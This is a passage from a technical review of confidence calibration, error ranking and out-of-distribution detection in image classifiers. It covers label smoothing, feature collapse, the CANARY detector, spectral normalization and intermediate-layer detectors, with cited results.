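Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and a larger $\beta$ means more compression.

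Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, developed a version in which one can choose $\beta$ after training. They train a network $h$ to send every example of a class to a fixed target point. They then shrink its output and the last layer's weights by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\beta}$ each, add random noise of variance $\beta$ to the features, and average the predicted probabilities over 30 noisy copies. They averaged the ECE over four image datasets and one of heart rhythms:

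| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy training | 6.04% |
| Ordinary training with temperature scaling | 1.62% |
| Bottleneck, no compression ($\beta=0$) | 4.43% |
| Bottleneck, $\beta$ tuned on held-out data | 1.02% |

Most of the advantage over temperature scaling comes from the heart-rhythm data, where temperature scaling made calibration worse. On FashionMNIST, temperature scaling gave the lower ECE.

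Their formulas help explain why this result is compatible with Wang and Zhang's. The target points form a simplex frame, so a network that hit them exactly on its training data would already have collapsed completely. Raising $\beta$ multiplies the average logits by $1-\beta$, much as a higher temperature would, and blurs the features with noise. It doesn't retrain the network or pull its outputs for one class closer together relative to the distance between classes. "Compression" in this experiment therefore largely corrects the logit scale, and Wang and Zhang had already made that correction before they measured the remaining error.

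Compression helped for a different reason in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024). Yoshida and Naganuma trained a network to sort coloured handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). In the two sets of training data, 10% and 20% of the low digits were green, but in the test data 90% were. A network that relied on colour would therefore make confident mistakes on the test data. They added a penalty on the variance of the features to a method meant to find cues that hold in every environment. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy on the test data rose and ECE fell. They attribute this to the penalty making the network discard colour and keeping it from fitting the training labels too closely.

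The effect of compression thus depends on what the network discards. Discarding a misleading cue such as colour removes a cause of errors, but if the network also loses the signs that an image is unusual or difficult, the remaining errors could be harder to recognise. The amount of compression matters too. In Wang and Zhang's networks, calibration improved through most layers as the features became more compressed, and deteriorated only in the last few. But neither bottleneck study measured how well confidence ranked errors below correct answers.

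### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Zhu and colleagues did measure the ranking, for several training methods that are known to improve calibration. Mixup trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Label smoothing and focal loss both discourage extreme confidence. These are the results for a 110-layer ResNet, where the AUROC is for separating correct answers from errors by confidence:

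| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Focal loss | 93.9% | 0.907 | 0.846 |

Label smoothing most weakened the ranking of correct answers above errors, while focal loss barely changed it. On CIFAR-100, focal loss reduced the ECE from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the AUROC fell slightly. Most scores designed for OOD detection also separated errors from correct answers less well than plain confidence did.

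To explain this, Zhu and colleagues split the expected loss of a probability forecast into three parts. Let $S$ be the predicted probabilities, $C$ the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same $S$, and $Q$ the true class probabilities for an individual input. For a suitable measure $d$ of the difference, such as the one based on log loss,

$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q,Y)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

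Suppose a network assigns 0.8 confidence to every photograph in two equally large groups, and classifies all of one group correctly but only 60% of the other. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 80% of the time overall, but its confidence does not distinguish the safe group from the risky one, which adds to the grouping loss. Zhu and colleagues argue that methods such as label smoothing lower confidence on every example and erase information about which ones are hard.

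In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, an earlier version of the study, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also tested CS-KD, a method that penalises differences between the predictions for images of the same class. This resembles within-class compression, but acts on the outputs rather than the features. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the AUROC by between 4 and 5.1 percentage points in four kinds of network. The result suggests that pushing a network to treat images of the same class alike can make its errors harder to tell from correct answers, although the researchers did not measure how the features changed.

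### A ranking that gets worse late in training

The closest evidence on late training is a pattern that Zhu and colleagues call *reliable overfitting*. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Late in training, its test accuracy kept rising, but the AUROC for separating correct answers from errors fell. They saw the same pattern with other networks and datasets. Growth in the logit scale probably does not explain this drop, because rescaling the logits hardly changes the ranking.

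Part of the decline could come from the network correcting its low-confidence errors, which can lower AUROC without making any remaining error harder to find. For example, a network might get 90 photographs right, all with 99% confidence, and 10 wrong, five with 60% confidence and five with 99%. Its AUROC is 0.75. If further training corrects the five uncertain errors and gives those photographs 99% confidence too, the remaining five errors are tied with all the correct answers and the AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the network has become more accurate. To rule out this explanation, a study would have to follow individual errors through training, or count how many remain among the accepted answers at each stage.

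Whatever the cause, long training does not have to produce a poor ranking. Zhu and colleagues looked for *flat minima*, settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They reasoned that turning a confidently correct answer into an error should take a large change in the weights, so a flat minimum should go with a wide confidence gap between correct answers and errors. One technique they used, sharpness-aware minimisation, computes each update at the nearby weights where the loss is highest. Another averages the weights from many points late in training.

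Combining the two raised the AUROC of the 110-layer ResNet from 0.901 to 0.941 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.849 to 0.874 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed about the same on CIFAR-10 and rose on CIFAR-100, so the better ranking did not come from adding errors that were easy to detect. The ECE on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 3.8% to 0.45%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a flatter solution relies less on misleading cues and leaves errors nearer the decision boundary. They tested this only through confidence, without measuring where the features lie.

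### How label smoothing favours errors

Label smoothing damaged the ranking most, and Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) worked out a reason in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Selective classification means answering only when a score such as confidence is high enough. The team trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes. For each network, they varied only the strength of the smoothing.

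Smoothing could slightly lower the error rate when the network answered everything. But when at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, the smoothed ImageNet networks could answer almost nothing. In one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of the sidewalk for road, but the smoothed network was extremely confident in this error while the other was much less certain.

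The explanation starts with the training target. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target for the labelled class is $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ instead of 1, and every other class gets $\alpha/K$ instead of 0. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for a given input and $p_k$ the network's estimate. The slopes of the expected loss with respect to the logit $z_k$, without and with smoothing, are

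$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-q_k,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{LS}}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\left[(1-\alpha)q_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}\right]$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of smoothing:

$$\alpha q_k-\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Under gradient descent, the term $\alpha q_k$ pushes each logit down in proportion to the true probability of its class. The term $\alpha/K$ is the same for all logits, so it cancels in the softmax. For the predicted class, $q_k$ is the probability that the prediction is correct, so smoothing pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be correct.

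Suppose two inputs have the same confidence, with ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$. The extra downward push on the top logit is $0.1\times(0.95-0.1)=0.085$ for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right, but only $0.1\times(0.3-0.1)=0.02$ for one with a 30% chance. Over many updates, the likely error's top logit rises relative to that of the likely correct answer.

If a network fitted the smoothed probabilities perfectly, every confidence would move towards $1/K$ by the same rule, and the ranking would not change. The argument applies only when some inputs are fitted less well than others, as they are in practice. It also concerns training updates, whereas the ranking matters on new inputs, so Xia and colleagues tested one of its predictions on new images. Among answers with the same confidence, errors had higher top logits than correct answers in the smoothed ResNet-50, but not in the ordinary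 one.

They then mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, which the networks should fit less well, and accepted the most confident 10% of answers. Of the 9,088 accepted answers, 168 were wrong without smoothing, 470 with $\alpha=0.1$, and 905 with $\alpha=0.3$. Most of the additional errors came from the sketches.

Dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size recovers much of the lost performance. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* had reported that this normalisation improves the ranking in some networks but not in others. Xia and colleagues explain that when two answers have the same softmax confidence, normalisation tends to give a lower score to the one with the higher top logit. That answer is more often the error in a smoothed network, but in an ordinary network the top logit adds little information, and normalisation changed little.

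The success of this correction is evidence against the fourth claim, that no detector can find the errors. Smoothing worsened the ranking by confidence, but the logits still contained information that separated errors from correct answers. A poor ranking by one score therefore does not show that the network has lost the information a better score would need.

### Looking where confidence does not

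The features may contain more of this information than the logits do. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) introduced CANARY, a detector that searches a trained network's features for signs of error that its confidence doesn't reveal. It doesn't require retraining the network.

Their starting point is the way confidence responds to a small change in the features. If the network predicts class $c$, its confidence is $p_c$, and differentiating the softmax gives

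$$\nabla_h p_c=p_c\Bigl(w_c-\sum_j p_j w_j\Bigr)$$

The gradient of confidence with respect to the features is a single vector. Moving the features a short way along it changes the confidence, but moving them at right angles to it has almost no effect. At any given point, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, therefore has 767 independent directions in which a small change leaves confidence nearly the same. The gradient's direction differs from one input to another, so the result is local. It holds even though the network's 1,000 logits can preserve all the information in its 768 features, because confidence reduces those logits to one number.

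In the same formula, as $p_c$ approaches 1, the sum in the brackets approaches $w_c$, so the whole vector approaches zero. Confidence then hardly responds to small changes in any direction.

The distance between an input's features and those of its predicted class could be used to flag errors, but Shin and Kim found that it mostly duplicates the information in the model's confidence. On ViT-B/16, comparing an input with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined the score with confidence. CANARY therefore removes the directions in which the features vary most before measuring distance.

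1. It collects the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, and finds their mean $\mu$ and the 512 directions of greatest variation, $V$. For a new input it keeps only the remainder, $r=(I-VV^\top)(h-\mu)$. For ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 directions.
2. It compares $r$ with the remainders of the training images in the predicted class, and records the distance to the 100th nearest.
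3. It turns this distance into a typicality score $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation images that had a larger distance. It converts confidence in the same way, so that $s_m$ is the share of those images with confidence no higher than the input's.
4. It combines the two as $w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$, with a weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images.

Suppose an error has higher confidence than 60% of the correct validation answers, but lies farther from its predicted class than 99% of them. With $w=0.8$, its score is $0.8\ln 0.6+0.2\ln 0.01$, or about −1.33. A correct answer in the middle of both rankings scores $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. Confidence alone would rank the error above this correct answer, but the combined score ranks it below.

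Shin and Kim tested each of five ImageNet networks on 75 combinations of image corruption and severity, a set of difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A), and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R), for a total of 385 conditions. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, minus the lowest value that any ranking could achieve with the same errors. By this measure, CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385. By AUROC, it did so in 379 and was never more than 0.0002 worse.

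The gains were consistent but mostly small. These are averages over the 77 conditions for three of the networks:

| Network | Weight on confidence | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, CANARY | Excess error, confidence alone | Excess error, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 5.82 points | 5.78 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 6.14 points | 5.69 points |
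| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 8.75 points | 7.80 points |

By this measure, CANARY removed about 11% of the avoidable errors for EfficientNet-B4 and less than 1% for ViT-B/16. One of the larger gains was on renditions with Swin-B, another transformer, where the AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.839. The consistency is also partly due to the design, because a combined score with 95% of its weight on confidence can seldom do much better or worse than confidence alone.

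The gains were largest where confidence already ranked errors poorly. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version whose confidence ranked errors less well gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC on average, and the other gained 0.08.

They also found that classes whose correctly classified training images were more scattered in the leftover directions had higher error rates on validation images, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64 in six networks. This is consistent with the idea that many errors come from ordinary scatter, but it does not show whether the errors in less scattered classes are harder to find.

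On their own, the leftover directions separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 in ViT-B/16, but only 0.55 to 0.57, not far above chance, in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. CANARY's average gains on corrupted CIFAR-100 images were 0.0044 and 0.0011 for these two networks, and a score based on distance to the decision boundary did better on both. These results don't establish that collapse removed the information from the leftover directions, even though experiments on neural collapse typically use small convolutional networks of this kind. Shin and Kim did not measure NC1, and the networks differed in many other ways. Yang and colleagues also found that a collapsed ResNet could keep detailed structure inside its clusters.

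CANARY can detect an error only if the input's features are unusual for the predicted class. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it misses inputs whose features are typical of the wrong class, as in a wrong-cluster error. They consider such inputs only a subset of the difficult natural images, and cite CANARY's gains on ImageNet-A as evidence that many errors do leave a signal in the features. On that set, however, the AUROC of ViT-B/16 rose only from 0.684 to 0.687. Errors remained almost as hard to separate from correct answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether CANARY missed a signal in the features or there was no signal to detect.

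## When the features no longer contain what would reveal the error

CANARY improved little on difficult natural photographs, perhaps because feature collapse had given many of them the same features as familiar images. If so, a better detector would need information those features don't contain.

### A network that needs only shape

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph in the car and truck example. Shape $s$ runs from −1 for a typical car to 1 for a typical truck, and colour $c$ runs from 0 for grey to 10 for bright purple. The training vehicles all have colours between 0 and 2, with the same mix of colours for cars as for trucks. A network can then label every vehicle from its shape alone, using the features

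$$h = (3.5\,s,\; 0)$$

A purple playground slide built in the shape of a truck has $s=1$ and $c=9$. Only its colour is unfamiliar, and the network has discarded colour, so the slide's features are (3.5, 0), the same as those of a typical grey truck. The network therefore labels it "truck" with 99.9% confidence.

For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any function $g$,

$$h(x_1)=h(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(h(x_1))=g(h(x_2))$$

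Confidence, Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training example are all functions of the features. So is the output of a detector trained on thousands of known errors. Each therefore gives the slide and the truck the same score.

Real features are rarely identical. If the second feature were $0.001c$ instead of zero, a detector could magnify the small difference and flag the slide, but only if ordinary trucks varied even less in that feature.

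Feature collapse can occur without neural collapse. In this example, the features have lost colour but still differ between trucks of different shapes, so the training features have not shrunk to a point. The reverse is also possible, if a network maps all its training trucks to one point but the slide to another. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the two kinds of collapse as closely related but distinct.

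Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrated feature collapse with a small experiment in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clouds of points in a plane, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the plane almost onto a single line, and a marked point that had been well away from both clouds landed on top of points from one class.

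They traced the problem partly to the way their type of model learns. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input gets further from the training examples. *Deep kernel learning* applies one to a network's features instead of to the raw input, and trains both together. Once the model fits the data, the main term left for training to reduce is

$$\log\,\bigl|K+\sigma^2 I\bigr|$$

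Here $K$ records how similar the features of each pair of training examples are, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise, and the bars denote a determinant. For two examples with similarity $k$, the determinant is $(1+\sigma^2)^2-k^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the log-determinant term is about 0.02 if the features are dissimilar ($k=0$) and about −3.9 if they coincide ($k=1$). Training therefore favours a network that moves features together. The term involves only training examples, so it explains why the network stops distinguishing inputs but not what features it will give an unfamiliar input. The term comes from Gaussian processes and has no direct counterpart in cross-entropy.

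### When training must discard information

Two theorems from 2025 state conditions under which a network is certain to lose the information that a detector needs. Both treat training as an information bottleneck, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y)$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ its features and $y$ the target of training. $I$ is mutual information, as before, but here a larger $\beta$ means less compression.

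The label blindness theorem, which Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, concerns networks that learn from a substitute task instead of class labels. It assumes that each input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the substitute task depends only on $x_1$. If the features contain everything the task needs and minimise $\mathcal{L}$, then

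$$I(x_2;z)=0$$

For example, suppose the task is to recognise people from photographs that show each of 16 people with each of four facial expressions equally often. Recording the person takes 4 bits, and recording both the person and the expression takes 6. Both sets of features do the task equally well, so the smaller one has the lower loss. Features that recorded only the expression would need 2 bits but could not do the task. The proof has the same three cases. Among features sufficient for the task, $I(z;y)$ is constant and only the size of $z$ matters, so the best features depend on $x_1$ alone.

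Choosing the training photographs by expression doesn't help. Person and expression are independent, so a training set of only happy, sad and neutral faces contains the same mix of people as the full set. The network therefore learns the same features, which can't be used to detect that an angry face is new.

To test this, the researchers set aside a random quarter of the classes in a dataset, trained on the rest, and measured how well various detectors flagged images from the missing classes. They call this *adjacent* OOD detection, because the unfamiliar images closely resemble the familiar ones. One network trained without labels used SimCLR, which trains it to produce similar features for altered copies of an image. Another learned to recognise how an image had been rotated. A diffusion model filled in masked parts of each image, and its detector scored how much the result differed from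 the original. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Detector | Trained with class labels? | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | Yes | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | No | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | No | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion model | No | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

Most of the detectors trained without labels performed close to chance. SimCLR did well when the unfamiliar images came from a different source, and reasonably well on held-out CIFAR classes, which look less alike, so standard tests can miss the problem. CLIPN, a detector built on a network trained on captioned images, reached 0.811 on the car models but at best 0.587 on the faces. The researchers point out that its training captions often named makes of car, while the word "angry" might describe a picture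 of a fist rather than a face.

### Discarding the signs of an unfamiliar source

The label blindness theorem doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to these classifiers by exchanging the roles of the two parts. Here $x_y$ determines the class, and $x_d$ marks the kind of source, or *domain*, such as whether an image is an X-ray. The paper assumes that the two parts are independent, that all training images come from one domain, and that compression is complete. Knowing that an image is an X-ray then doesn't help to name the disease, and nearly the same proof gives $I(x_d;z)=0$. The paper's example is Barney, a purple cartoon character that a model might classify as a dinosaur because the model ignores colour.

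Complete compression is a strong condition. If the image determines the label, the smallest sufficient features have $H(z)=I(z;y)=H(y)$, where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a quantity. These features contain only the label, so each class has exactly one feature vector. This would be neural collapse on new images from the training domain, but Hui and colleagues found that test features kept a clear spread in every network they trained. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also recovered structure from inside collapsed clusters that complete compression would have removed. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that complete compression may not occur in practice. They treat ordinary training as a variant of the bottleneck, although cross-entropy has no explicit term that penalises $I(x;z)$.

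The independence condition can fail too. If most of the training trucks had been red, colour would have helped predict the class, and training would have favoured keeping it.

Another limitation is that the theorem measures information only over the training images, so a feature that carries none could still help detect an unfamiliar image. For example, a network could contain a unit that responds only to purple. No training vehicle is purple, so the unit always outputs zero during training, but the slide would still activate it. Weight decay might remove such a unit over a long run, because losing it wouldn't increase the loss on any training example. Long training would then lead directly to feature collapse, but neither paper tested how detection changes as training continues.

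For partial compression, both papers use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate any detector can be with a given amount of information. When familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common, the error rate $e$ of a detector that reads $z$ satisfies

$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\;\ge\;1-I$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that $z$ carries about whether the image is familiar. With 0.1 bits, the detector must be wrong at least 32% of the time, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. The inequality is also useful in reverse, since a detector with an error rate of 1% proves that the features carry at least 0.92 bits. A poor detector proves nothing of the kind, because it may have failed to use information that was there.

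Yang, Kar and colleagues tested their account on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, leaf diseases and microscope images of colon tissue. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset and trained on the rest, repeating this with five random choices of held-out classes. One of their networks was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for another 300 epochs on the single-domain dataset. The unfamiliar images came either from the held-out classes or from other domains, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays.

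The table shows their averages for this network over ten of the datasets. The measure, FPR95, is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that guesses at random scores 95%, and a perfect one scores zero.

| Detector | Source of its information | FPR95, held-out classes | FPR95, foreign images |
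|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Classifier | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Classifier | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | Classifier | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | DinoV2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DinoV2 filter, then nearest neighbours | Both | 64.3% | 2.5% |

DinoV2, a network trained on a wide variety of images, which the researchers left unchanged, almost always detected foreign images but was poor at detecting new classes from the same domain. They therefore used it as a filter that flags any image further from its 50th-nearest training image than 99% of training images are. A detector that uses the classifier's own features checks the rest. For the colon images, FPR95 on foreign sources was 53.0% using confidence and 0.2% using the filter and nearest neighbours.

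The filter works less well when the training set is varied. One collection of rock photographs included outliers such as a marble countertop, which pushed the threshold so high that FPR95 remained at 52.5%. Letting the filter flag 2% of training images instead of 1% cut FPR95 to 27.9%.

These experiments show that confidence can miss images that any person would reject and that a second network can detect them, but not that the classifier's features had lost the information. On the colon images, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 12.5%, compared with 53.0% for confidence from the same network, so much of the evidence was still in the network. Yang, Kar and colleagues say that they did not measure $I(x_d;z)$ and that it could be large even where detection is poor.

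### Making the features preserve distance

Another remedy is to prevent the loss during training. The usual approach is a *bi-Lipschitz constraint*, which limits how much the network may shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs:

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d_F\bigl(h(x_1),h(x_2)\bigr)\;\le\; K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $d_I$ is distance between inputs, $d_F$ is distance between features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower limit rules out feature collapse. The network that ignores colour violates this limit, because a grey truck and the purple slide are 9 apart as inputs but 0 apart as features. The upper limit keeps small changes in an image from moving its features far.

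The lower limit also restricts neural collapse. If two training examples of trucks are 10 apart and $K_L$ is 0.1, their features must stay at least 1 apart no matter how long training lasts.

Most methods try to enforce the constraint with residual connections and *spectral normalization*. A residual layer adds a correction $r(x)$ to its input and outputs $x+r(x)$. Since the original input is still part of the output, two different inputs tend to remain different. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and spectral normalization rescales the weights to keep this factor below a chosen value. If the correction can stretch distances by at most a factor $q$, then

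$$(1-q)\,\|x_1-x_2\|\;\le\;\|x_1+r(x_1)-x_2-r(x_2)\|\;\le\;(1+q)\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

With $q=0.5$, one layer at most halves a distance, but ten such layers could shrink it about a thousandfold, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If $q$ is 1 or more, the lower limit is zero or negative, so there is no guarantee. van Amersfoort and colleagues set the normalization constant to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also note that the steps that reduce an image's resolution don't satisfy the constraint. In practice, spectral normalization encourages the network to preserve distances but doesn't ensure that it does.

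Two deep-kernel models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested with and without spectral normalization to measure how well their uncertainty flagged photographs of house numbers. With spectral normalization, the AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one model and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. But the models without it used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, while those with it used a wide ResNet. An ordinary softmax classifier with the same wide ResNet and no spectral normalization already reached 0.932, so much of the improvement may have come from the change of network.

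Their method, DUE, also helped to find errors when predicting how much a treatment would benefit each patient, using a dataset of about 750 people. When DUE referred its least certain 10% of predictions to an expert, its typical error was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred 10% at random.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the Gaussian process was necessary at all. Their method trains a residual network with spectral normalization and ordinary cross-entropy. After training, it fits one bell-shaped distribution to the training features of each class and adds them up:

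$$q(z)=\sum_{y} q(y)\,q(z\mid y)$$

A low density $q(z)$ marks an input as unfamiliar. If the density is high, the method uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities to judge whether the input is ambiguous between known classes. For a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, these were the AUROCs for flagging unfamiliar images:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
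| Feature density, constrained network | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Softmax entropy, five networks together | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

One constrained network did about as well as five ordinary networks together, and its accuracy matched that of a single ordinary network. Ensembles work partly because networks trained on the same data can disagree about an unfamiliar input. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction is about equally uncertain for two inputs, but its members disagree more about one of them. The researchers prove that at least some members are then individually more certain about that input than about the other. A single network's confidence on an unfamiliar input can therefore depend on which network training happens to produce.

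A harder test used ImageNet-O, photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected because a network classified them confidently even though they belonged to none of its classes. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy was at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.51, while feature density reached 0.594. Feature density reached 0.632 with a wider ResNet, but only 0.517 with VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalization. Even in the constrained networks, many of these photographs must have had features in regions where the features of familiar photographs are common.

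### Problems with the distance constraint

Spectral normalization preserves the ordinary distance between lists of pixel values. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that this distance has little meaning for images. Moving a truck a few pixels to the left may change thousands of values without changing what the picture shows, while a small detail that turns the truck into another object may change only a few. A network that preserves pixel distance may therefore use its features to represent differences that don't matter.

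Several such methods were trained on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularization, then tested on rotated digits. Stronger regularization clearly improved the ranking of correct answers above errors only for MIR, which trains the network to preserve enough information to reconstruct its input and places no limit on distances.

They also tested whether the methods could find errors as well as unfamiliar inputs. On corrupted CIFAR images, they measured the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones:

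| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| SNGP (spectral normalization with a Gaussian process) | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 |

In a driving simulator with lower sun and heavier rain than in training, the AUROC of deep deterministic uncertainty for detecting errors dropped to 0.467, slightly worse than chance, against 0.854 for softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues explain that features also contain information unrelated to whether the answer is right, so rain, for example, can make the features of an obvious truck unusual. SNGP did better because it derives its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities. The test covered only the density score of deep deterministic uncertainty, while the full method also uses softmax entropy for ambiguous familiar inputs.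 Still, the result shows that feature density can be a poor way to find errors even when the features retain enough information to reveal unfamiliar inputs.

Later experiments also cast doubt on how much spectral normalization contributes. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with both residual connections and a limit on stretching. They attribute most of the protection against feature collapse to the residual connections. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues had already suggested these might account for part of their own results. Residual connections and the limit together improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue.

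The full constraint also made networks trained on grey digits less accurate on coloured ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that forcing a network to represent colour lets an irrelevant difference influence its answers. In the vehicle example, a network that represents colour can flag the purple slide, but it may also misclassify a purple truck that the colour-blind network would get right.

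Adding a reconstruction task was not a reliable substitute. In small two-dimensional examples, information that did not help separate the classes could still disappear completely. Reconstruction gave small improvements on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-100. Broad pretraining had a larger effect. For the deep-kernel method DUE, pretraining on ImageNet before training on CIFAR-100 raised the average OOD detection score from 80 to 90 out of 100 and accuracy from 72% to 82%. A network trained to distinguish many kinds of images starts with more of the information that it would not have learned from a narrow task.

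### Reading an earlier layer

A trained network may still hold the missing information in its intermediate features. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so early layers contain at least as much information as later ones, although distances between their outputs are less informative about class. The *probabilistic skip connections* of Jimenez and Katzfuss use a layer between the early and late ones, without retraining the network.

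To choose the layer, they compute two numbers for each one. The first is the share of the variation in the training images that lies within classes:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)}$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of all the training examples around the global mean. The other is accuracy on validation images when each image gets the label of the nearest class mean in that layer. Among the layers where the within-class share is above 0.2, they take the most accurate, and sometimes combine two neighbouring layers if the share is close to that limit. At a share of 0.2, the typical distance of a training example from its class mean is half the typical distance from a class mean to the global mean.

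The output of such a layer can be very large. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a full covariance matrix would be 131,072 by 131,072. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore compress the output to a much shorter vector and check that neither measure changes much. They then fit class distributions to these vectors, as in deep deterministic uncertainty, and train a new linear classifier on them to make the predictions.

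In ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed the drop below 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, the drop came earlier, but some layers before the drop were nearly as accurate as the last layer. Spectral normalization thus left more within-class variation in the features, but the network without it still had similar variation in earlier layers.

They reproduced the loss of one attribute in a small network. Each input had two random values, and only the sign of the first determined the class, apart from rare label noise. With tight spectral normalization, changing the irrelevant second value still changed the final features. With looser normalization, it changed the features of an earlier layer but not the final ones. If the second value were colour, a detector reading the final layer would miss the purple slide, but one reading the earlier layer could catch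 it.

On real images, the gain depended on the network. Jimenez and Katzfuss trained networks on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits and tried to flag pictures of clothing. For VGG-16, using the intermediate layer instead of the final features raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. For a ResNet-18, it was 0.99 with either, and adding spectral normalization also gave 0.99. This agrees with the finding that residual connections already prevent much of the loss.

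In a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the method also lowered the ECE from 2.3% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Bypassing the last layers improved calibration, as freezing the top layers early did for Wang and Zhang. But Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.85% for the same type of network after temperature scaling, so a single correction to the logits could account for most of the improvement.

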